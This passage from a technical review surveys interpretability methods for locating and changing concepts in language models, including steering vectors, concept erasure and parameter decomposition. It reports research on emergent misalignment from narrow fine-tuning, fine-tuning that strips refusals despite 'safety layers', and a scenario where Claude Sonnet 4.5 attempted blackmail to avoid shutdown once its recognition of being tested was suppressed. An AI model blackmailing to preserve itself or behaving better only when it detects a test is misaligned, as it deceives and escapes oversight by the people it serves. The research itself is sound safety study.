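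Later layers can recompute a concept even after perfect linear erasure. Suppose the stream holds two independent signals, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree, so that z = ab. Neither signal covaries with z, so LEACE changes neither. But an MLP can multiply them and write the result along a new direction, where a linear reader can use it. The next scrub would remove that direction, but the researchers scrubbed only the input to each whole layer. In a model that runs attention before the MLP, the MLP can therefore still read what the heads in the same layer have just added.

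Erasure also removes anything correlated with the concept. If most words in "-ing" are verbs, removing information about verbs also removes some information about endings. SPLINCE, a later variant, also requires the edited vectors to keep their covariance with a chosen task. As a control, Belrose and colleagues erased random information at every layer in seven models. Prediction error barely changed, with the largest rise from 0.90 to 0.99. A much larger rise after erasing parts of speech would therefore be due to what was erased, not just to editing every layer.

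### Features that write to many layers

Scrubbing needs a labelled concept. Dictionary methods instead look for features without labels, and crosscoders can follow one feature while its direction drifts. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read before one MLP and help to predict several, goes further and describes what causes what:

a(k) = ReLU(W_enc(k) x(k) + b_enc(k))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l) + b_dec(l)

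Here x(k) is the stream before the MLP in layer k, a(k) lists the activations of the features that read there, and ŷ(l) is the estimate of what the MLP in layer l writes. (In practice, the ReLU also sets small positive values to zero.)

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with these transcoders. For one prompt at a time, they froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their original values and added error terms to correct for the transcoders' errors. In this replacement model, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. Drawing the larger contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which shows how the model may have reached its answer on that prompt. Working with one prompt at a time also removes one source of interference, the virtual weights between features that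 are never active together.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Without the error terms, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position.

A more basic problem is that a replacement can produce the right outputs through the wrong computation. Suppose the original model derives B from A in layer 5 and C from B in layer 9. A transcoder feature that detects A could write C directly into the output of layer 9, because B always follows from A in the training text. The two models would then give the same outputs on every ordinary prompt, but changing B would change C only in the original model. This is why Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. Such tests can confirm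 individual arrows, but researchers still have to check each feature's links to other features on each new prompt.

### A workspace of concepts that a model can put into words

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic released a study of directions that keep their meaning across many tasks, with a summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In the paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind is a small amount of information shared by many specialised processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

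For each layer, they computed how a small change in the stream affects the final layer's stream at the same token and at all later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J(l) = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x_l(t), over t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the matrix J(l) by the unembedding matrix U gives one direction per vocabulary word, called a J-lens vector. Moving the residual stream along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity matrix.

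The J-space is the set of points you can reach by adding up a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the stream. Its contents were meaningful only in layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To swap one concept for another, the researchers measured the stream's coordinates along the two concepts' vectors, exchanged them, and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. They generally did this at every token and over a range of layers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. On 50 such questions, swapping the unstated concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and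 54% in Haiku 4.5.

To test completeness, the researchers estimated a direction for each unstated concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, even though that part typically held only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

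The test for stability was to use the same swap in several questions. For example, replacing "France" with "China" should change a country's capital, language and continent together. Across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The swaps mostly failed where the original concept's vector was only weakly present before the swap, so a J-lens vector can be a poor match for how the model represents some concepts.

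The same concept can also have routes outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and answered questions about French authors. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step, to near zero in the strongest version, but left scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests almost unchanged. A swap therefore controls some uses of a piece of information and not others, and the researchers have no general way to predict which.

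*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache et al., 2026) includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Using Qwen 3.6 27B, the team reproduced several of the main findings, but not the experiments on poetry and arithmetic. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may simply overlap, so that swapping one country for another also swaps their capitals.

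Gurnee and colleagues had tested this explanation in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the unstated concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which would be unexpected if both swaps worked through the same direction. Nanda finds this evidence persuasive and thinks the Qwen questions may have been too easy. The failed replications may also be due to a weaker model or mistakes in the experiments, so the result is better established for Claude than for language models in general.

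Nanda also points out that errors in a direction matter more for changing the stream than for only reading it. If a vector captures a concept imperfectly, removing it leaves part of the concept behind. Subtracting more of the vector to compensate also subtracts more of the error, which may disturb something else.

One of the safety experiments shows another problem with specificity. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When they removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour. But Nanda notes that the intervention also makes the model less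 likely to write such words, and what a model has written affects what it does next. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from the effect of no longer recognising the test.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that MLPs respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, and that a small set of attention heads copies these vectors between tokens. We would expect this if many components share these directions as an interface. But they say they have no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of self-contained modules. In a response included by Dehaene and colleagues, Butlin and other researchers suggest that a model may instead have many circuits that overlap to different degrees.

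### Parts of the weights

A permanent change has to alter the weights, and the matrices of a particular layer may not be the natural parts to alter. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting all of a network's parameters, θ, into a sum:

θ = θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_C

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's parameters into parts, each of which can include weights from several layers. The parts must add up to the original parameters, only a few should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. In small networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including some spread over more than one layer.

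The method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another, and trains a small network to estimate how much each piece matters on a given input. If g is that estimate, between 0 and 1, the method multiplies the piece by

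m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and a piece with g = 0 can have any strength. Training rewards low values of g, but penalises changes in the network's output.

Because the method weakens many pieces at once, it can find interchangeable pieces that single ablations miss. When it randomly weakens two such pieces together, the output changes, so at least one of them must get a high score.

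The terms that Merullo and colleagues deleted from attention heads are a simpler version of the same kind of unit. In singular value decomposition, those terms are selected by their size, whereas in parameter decomposition, pieces are selected by whether the output depends on them.

The evidence for this approach comes mainly from toy networks, though follow-up work has extended it to small transformers such as GPT-2. Turner, Wu and Batson note that the method is still subject to interference, because pieces in different layers affect one another through the residual stream and so will also have large virtual weights that serve no purpose. A small, readable decomposition may also be wrong about the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori in which transformers trained to have mostly zero weights yielded small, interpretable circuits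 that could misrepresent how the model computed its answer.

### Comparing the candidates

No candidate passes all four tests. The best-supported unit for changing a concept a model uses in its reasoning is a direction for that concept. The direction is adjusted for each layer, and the change is made at many layers and tokens. Parts of the weights are promising for permanent changes, but their advantage over heads and MLPs is unproven in large models.

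| Unit | Specificity | Completeness | Stability | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream at one site | Poor: moves everything stored there | Poor: other tokens still carry the information | Poor: the important site shifts with wording | Partial: a real vector among streams from another run |
| Head, MLP or neuron | Usually poor: many have several jobs | Poor: later components compensate | Poor: roles vary with the task | Better with replacement than with zeroing |
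| Path between two components | Good: changes what one receiver reads | Poor: leaves all other paths open | Uncertain: has to be checked on each task | Partial: can combine states that never occur together |
| Direction or low-rank channel at one site | Good for known channels | Partial: other channels carry the same signal | Good for position signals, whatever the names | Good within the normal range, poor if it uses a dormant pathway |
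| Concept erased at every layer | Partial: also removes correlated information | Good against linear readers, not against nonlinear ones | Good for the label used in fitting | Uncertain: the edited vectors may match no real input |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | Partial: depends on how well it matches the model | Partial: misses errors and changes in attention | The feature is fixed, but its links vary by prompt | Depends on how far one changes it |
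| J-lens vector across layers | Good in many reasoning tasks | Good for reasoning, poor for automatic text continuation | Good for countries, poor for numbers | Partial: the rest of the stream keeps the old concept |
| Part of the weights | Good in toy networks | Tested by weakening many parts together | Fixed weights, but roles in large models are unknown | Largely untested |

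## Can a change made at one layer control the model's behaviour?

Swapping one concept for another works best when researchers do it at many layers and tokens. Yet a very small addition to one layer can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to its training examples. This could mean that the layer holds the behaviour, or that later layers produce it after reading the addition from the shared stream.

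### A single adapter at layer 24

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions that didn't mention code. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

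In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a much smaller change. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Their smallest version changed only the MLP's output matrix W in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. If h lists the activations of that MLP's neurons, the MLP now writes

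W′h = Wh + b(a · h)

The adapter computes a single number, a · h, from its input h and adds the vector b to the stream in proportion to that number. Training sets only a and b, which together contain about 19,000 parameters in a model with 14 billion. After training on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, the model gave misaligned answers to roughly 10 to 20% of unrelated questions. The unmodified model gave practically none.

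Adding a vector to a model's activations, without changing any weights, can induce emergent misalignment, as the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) states. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took the difference between a Qwen2.5 model's average residual stream on misaligned responses and its average on aligned ones. They added this direction at one late layer of another model that shared only its pretraining with the first. That model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length.

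One direction at one layer was enough to cause a small amount of misalignment. Removing that direction from a model that harmful training had already misaligned reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half of the misalignment didn't depend on it. All of these results come from one model family, and some come from a single training run.

A smaller change to the weights can do more harm than a larger one. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with low-rank adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter can't easily learn the specific task, so it strengthens a general "persona" direction that the model already has, while a model with enough capacity can learn to write insecure code without doing so. But the explanation depends on the data, because full fine-tuning on bad medical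 advice produced broad misalignment, in about 24% of answers.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used directions of this kind to control character traits in *Persona Vectors*. They studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure uses it to obtain responses with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their average activations:

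v(l) = mean of x(l) with the trait − mean of x(l) without it

Adding a positive multiple of v(l) to the stream strengthens the trait, and a negative multiple suppresses it. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for every layer, steered with each one in turn, and chose the layer where steering changed the trait most, rather than the layer where a probe could most easily detect it.

Strong steering reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues found that scores fell less when they added the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards. Adding the vector leaves less of the trait for the weights to learn. Suppose the training examples require a strength of 3 along the vector. If the experimenter adds 2, the weights only have to supply the remaining 1, and only that much remains when the steering stops.

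By the same arithmetic, subtracting 2 during training would force the weights to supply 5. This may explain why a model's misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% when Drake and Eberstadt steered it *away* from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. Random directions of matched size caused no such increase, and the result held in three training runs. Drake and Eberstadt argue instead that the persona is part of a more distributed solution when the training examples are openly harmful. Under either explanation, the same vector at the same layer can have opposite effects when applied during training and afterwards.

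### Why one point of entry can be enough

Because the stream is shared, the adapter at layer 24 can cause misaligned answers just by writing a vector, b, that later components already read. About half of the network comes after the adapter, and every component there whose input weights overlap with b can respond. ROME's fact edits are also rank-one, and they succeeded at layers where tracing hadn't found the fact.

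If this is right, the signal should normally reach the stream from several places, even when an experimenter can insert it at one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, with adapters on both the attention and MLP matrices. For each version, they estimated a misalignment direction at all 36 layers, then measured how much closer the trained model's stream was to that direction than the original model's stream was.

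Haseeb and Tahir chose layer 23, where this gap was largest for the medical and financial models and nearly tied for largest for the sports model. Adding the direction there raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20, from 7 to 10 out of 20, and from 30 to 48 out of 80. The first two increases could be due to chance. They note that choosing this layer doesn't identify where the misalignment first arises.

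To find what had written the direction, they copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads in the earlier layers from the trained model into the original. The five most influential heads in each model were between layers 17 and 22, and three of them were the same in all three models. Copying all five together reproduced about 22% of the gap at layer 23 in the medical model and about half of it in the other two. The rest must have come from other components or combinations of components.

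They then did the reverse, replacing the five heads' outputs in each trained model with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing those layers. The effect was weakest in the medical model, where the five heads also accounted for the smallest share of the gap. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and the exact percentages could change considerably with other prompts. But both measurements suggest that a few heads in several layers together supply a signal that one can also add at layer 23.

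### What makes one depth better than another?

Suppose the component that reads a direction v in layer k changes some behaviour by r(k) for each unit of v. If we ignore normalisation and any reaction by the layers in between, adding one unit after layer l changes the behaviour by

effect(l) = r(l+1) + r(l+2) + … + r(L)

The earliest layer usually isn't the best place to intervene, even though, if all the readers push the same way, this sum can only shrink as l increases. An adapter can't detect when to act until earlier layers have computed the relevant information. A fixed steering vector doesn't need that information, but researchers usually estimate it from activations at the layer where they add it, and at an early layer the trait may not yet have a clear direction. The same vector is also larger relative to the stream at an early layer, where the stream's norm is smaller, and more layers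 follow that could undo its effect.

ROME's edits fit this account. They worked even at layer 1, because ROME doesn't estimate its vector from activations there. They failed only at the last layer, where no later layers remained to read the change.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at two depths in each of two models. The benchmark measures whether steering makes a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

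| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

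The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger one 42, so the later site is about three quarters of the way through each. Difference in means, the method behind persona vectors, scored 40% lower at the later site than at the earlier one in the smaller model, and 50% lower in the larger model. Different concepts were tested at each layer, but prompting scored almost the same on each set, so the concepts tested at the later site don't seem to have been harder.

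The later layers hadn't lost the information either. Wu and colleagues measured how often each direction ranked a text containing the concept above one without it. Difference in means did so about 95% of the time at both layers of the smaller model, and 96% and 92% in the larger one. The concept was still easy to read at a depth where adding its direction had much less effect, as one would expect if fewer layers remained to respond to it. But LoReFT's effect hardly depended on depth, so a more flexible change can apparently still work through the remaining layers.

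Choosing the layer where a probe works best can therefore be a mistake. On average, linear probes detected concepts about as well as difference in means (0.940 against 0.942), but steering with the probes' directions scored much lower (0.098 against 0.239). *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) steered at the layer that best separated misaligned from aligned responses. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, but confirming that the layer is the best one for steering would require testing the neighbouring layers too.

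The AxBench comparison gives good evidence that simple steering works worse late in the network, but it tested only two layers per model, neither of them very early, so it can't show which layer is best. The J-lens vectors weren't meaningful in early layers, which suggests that a layer can also be too early for estimated directions to work. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable first choice, but the best depth depends on the trait, the model and the kind of change.

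### Do "safety layers" hold a model's refusals?

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small group of neighbouring layers makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. They first compared the residual streams at the last token of different prompts. Starting in the middle layers of four chat models, the average angle between a normal and a malicious prompt was larger than the angle between two normal prompts. The gap widened quickly there, then levelled off. In the three models whose pretrained versions were available, no noticeable gap appeared before safety training.

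To find the boundaries more precisely, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counted refusals. The models already refused most malicious requests, so the count could not rise much. They therefore used 721 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill the process". They kept the range that changed the number of refusals most, which was layers 11 to 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

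| Layers of Phi-3-mini scaled | Refusals with weights × 0.8 | Refusals with weights × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 270 |
| 13–15 | 237 | 279 |
| 12–15 | 182 | 293 |
| 11–15 | 149 | 368 |
| 10–15 | 177 | 350 |
| 9–15 | 163 | 330 |
| 11–16 | 181 | 311 |

Scaling up and scaling down picked out the same layers, which is good evidence for the range. But this shows where refusal is sensitive to scaling, which isn't necessarily where the model stores it. In the four-axis example, strengthening layer 1 raises the output on axis 4, although layer 3 writes that output. Scaling is also crude. Each sublayer applies at least two matrices in succession, so multiplying them all by 1.2 can make its write 1.44 times as large or more. That also changes the scale at which later layers read everything else. At a factor of 1.5, Llama 3 8B answered "How to kill time?" by repeating a sentence about trying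 to make a smile.

Li and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning models on harmless questions whose answers all began with "Sure, the answer is:", then testing them on 520 malicious requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of these requests that the models answered rose by an average of 58 percentage points. When the researchers froze the safety layers during training, it rose by less than 3 points. Freezing other groups of neighbouring layers gave no such protection. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken refusal largely by changing the safety layers.

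Freezing the safety layers wasn't enough to preserve refusal, though. After fine-tuning on 1,000 normal and 200 malicious examples with these layers frozen, Llama 2 7B still answered 68% of the test requests, and Phi-3-mini answered 79%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these figures to 94% and 99%. If the safety layers determined whether the model refused and the other layers only carried that out, freezing them should have preserved refusal. Evidently, changes elsewhere can alter what the safety layers receive or how later layers use their output.

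Wei Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried a different method. They removed layers and measured how much less safe the model became. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the safety layers this method found in Llama 2 "differ entirely" from their own. The two groups defined "safety layers" differently, so this isn't a failed replication. But if refusal were stored in particular layers, two reasonable methods of looking for it should have found at least some of the same ones.

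One could test more directly whether the safety layers store refusal behaviour by copying only those layers into the pretrained model and counting refusals. Li and colleagues copied the second half of Llama 3 8B Instruct into its pretrained version. The resulting model answered questions better but still didn't refuse malicious ones, so the later layers evidently depend on something from the earlier ones. Plausibly, the middle layers help write a signal that a request is harmful, and later layers turn that signal into a refusal. This would agree with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the stream.

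### How reliable is steering?

Asking the model for the concept in a prompt worked best in AxBench, with an average score of 0.894 over both models and depths. LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.615. ReFT-r1, which learns to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time, scored 0.543, the highest of the methods that steer along one direction. Difference in means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Prompting improved by almost half with the larger model, and none of the steering methods improved as much.

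This comparison favours prompting in some ways. The task was to mention a concept, which is easy to request in words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the labels they took from sparse autoencoders were shallow. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes their verdict on sparse autoencoders, claiming in its full title that they can outperform simple baselines. It tests concepts from several Stack Exchange forums on the same 9-billion-parameter model. People also use steering where prompting works badly, such as to suppress a trait that a user's prompt tries to bring out. For ordinary control of style or subject, though, a new steering method should have to beat a well-written prompt.

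AxBench found that, with every steering method tested, the model followed instructions less well as the steering vector got longer. At the earlier layers, lengthening the vector made the intended concept appear more often up to a point and then less often, while at the later layers the concept generally kept appearing more often. Perhaps a very long vector added early disrupts so many later computations that the model can no longer express even the concept.

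Wu and colleagues allowed for this by trying 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

A change that works on average can also fail on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the same vector could have very different effects on different prompts, and sometimes pushed the answer the wrong way. Emergent misalignment also varies between prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on each test question before harmful fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer that question afterwards. The effect of a narrow change therefore depends partly on what the model already computes for a given prompt.

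The direction may not carry over from one case to another. Earlier work reported cosine similarities of about 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. However, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* concludes that the directions are specific to each domain, with no single vector for "evilness". Drake and Eberstadt describe them as partly shared. Haseeb and Tahir's results also suggest partial sharing. When they moved the outputs of the three common heads from one trained model to another, the transferred outputs had 59 to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preferences.

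A steering direction can work without exactly matching the direction the model uses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) estimated an honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial data. Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the old direction raised its honesty above the original level but only partly undid the misalignment. The paper concludes that fine-tuning didn't rotate the honesty direction, but the result doesn't require this. If the new direction had a cosine of 0.7 with the old one, the old vector would still have 70% of its effect.

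The effects of a change may also be delayed. Guda found that disturbing the few directions along which prompts differ most changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next most variable group of directions changed it only several tokens later. A test that measures only the next token would miss the delayed effect.

### Steering at several layers

If a direction changes from layer to layer, an experimenter can steer with a matching vector at each of several layers. Laptev and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B using their chains of matched features, and report that targeting several features at once can improve steering. This could help because each vector would fit its own layer, and because later additions could replace what intervening layers had removed.

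A third possible reason for any gain is that steering at several layers is stronger overall. A vector added at five layers accumulates in the stream, so a component after the last of them may read five times as much of it as it would after a single addition. In that case, a larger vector at one layer could have produced the same gain. A fair comparison would tune the strength separately for one layer and for several, then compare how much of the trait each produced at the same loss in general ability.

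### Has the behaviour changed, or the goal?

If a model gives fewer misaligned answers to a set of test questions, its behaviour on those questions has changed, but its goal may not have. To show that its goal has changed, one would need evidence that it pursues different ends across situations, including when the familiar way of reaching them is blocked. A change in the model's beliefs can also change its behaviour. In the blackmail scenario described above, for example, the intervention may have stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising a test without changing its goals.

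The closest evidence comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, who tried to stop emergent misalignment from developing. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on incorrect financial advice, and used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to look for features that had changed. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the trained one. Then they trained the original model again with an added penalty:

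total loss = training loss + λ Σ (change in each chosen feature towards misalignment)²

The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction, and λ sets its strength. The aim was for the model to learn to give bad financial advice without misbehaving elsewhere. Without the penalty, it gave misaligned answers to 40% of general test questions. With a very strong penalty, this fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze all the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence. Blocking the same features also worked for other kinds of harmful training data, and a moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average over six domains. Blocking features at the final layer was much less effective.

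Constraining a few directions at one layer controlled broad behaviour very well for one pass through the training data. With more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the layers after layer 20 were frozen, so the model could get around the block without changing them. Replacing the stream at layer 20 with the original model's stream during generation removed the misalignment. The signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, and a new search found other features there that could steer it. Blocking both the old and new features kept misalignment lower.

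The most likely explanation is that the model learned to carry a similar signal in other directions. The penalty blocked one direction, but the signal it had carried was still useful on the training examples. This is the completeness problem again, except that here training pushes the model to use the directions that remain unblocked.

Training on the same examples can also leave a model with different general tendencies. Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour. Broad misalignment after training on insecure code fell from 4.75% to zero. One interpretation is that the model learned to write bad code when asked, rather than to be the kind of assistant that writes it unprompted. How a behaviour generalises is closer to what people mean by a disposition than a score on one test is, but the evidence still consists of answers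 to short questions.

None of these experiments shows that a change at one layer gave a model a new goal. A better test would use long tasks in which the model could reach the same outcome in several ways. The experimenter would steer the model towards a new outcome at one layer, then block the method the steered model usually chose. If the model switched to another method of reaching the new outcome, and kept doing so in unfamiliar tasks, that would be evidence that its goal had changed. If it returned to its old behaviour, the steering had probably changed only a habit.
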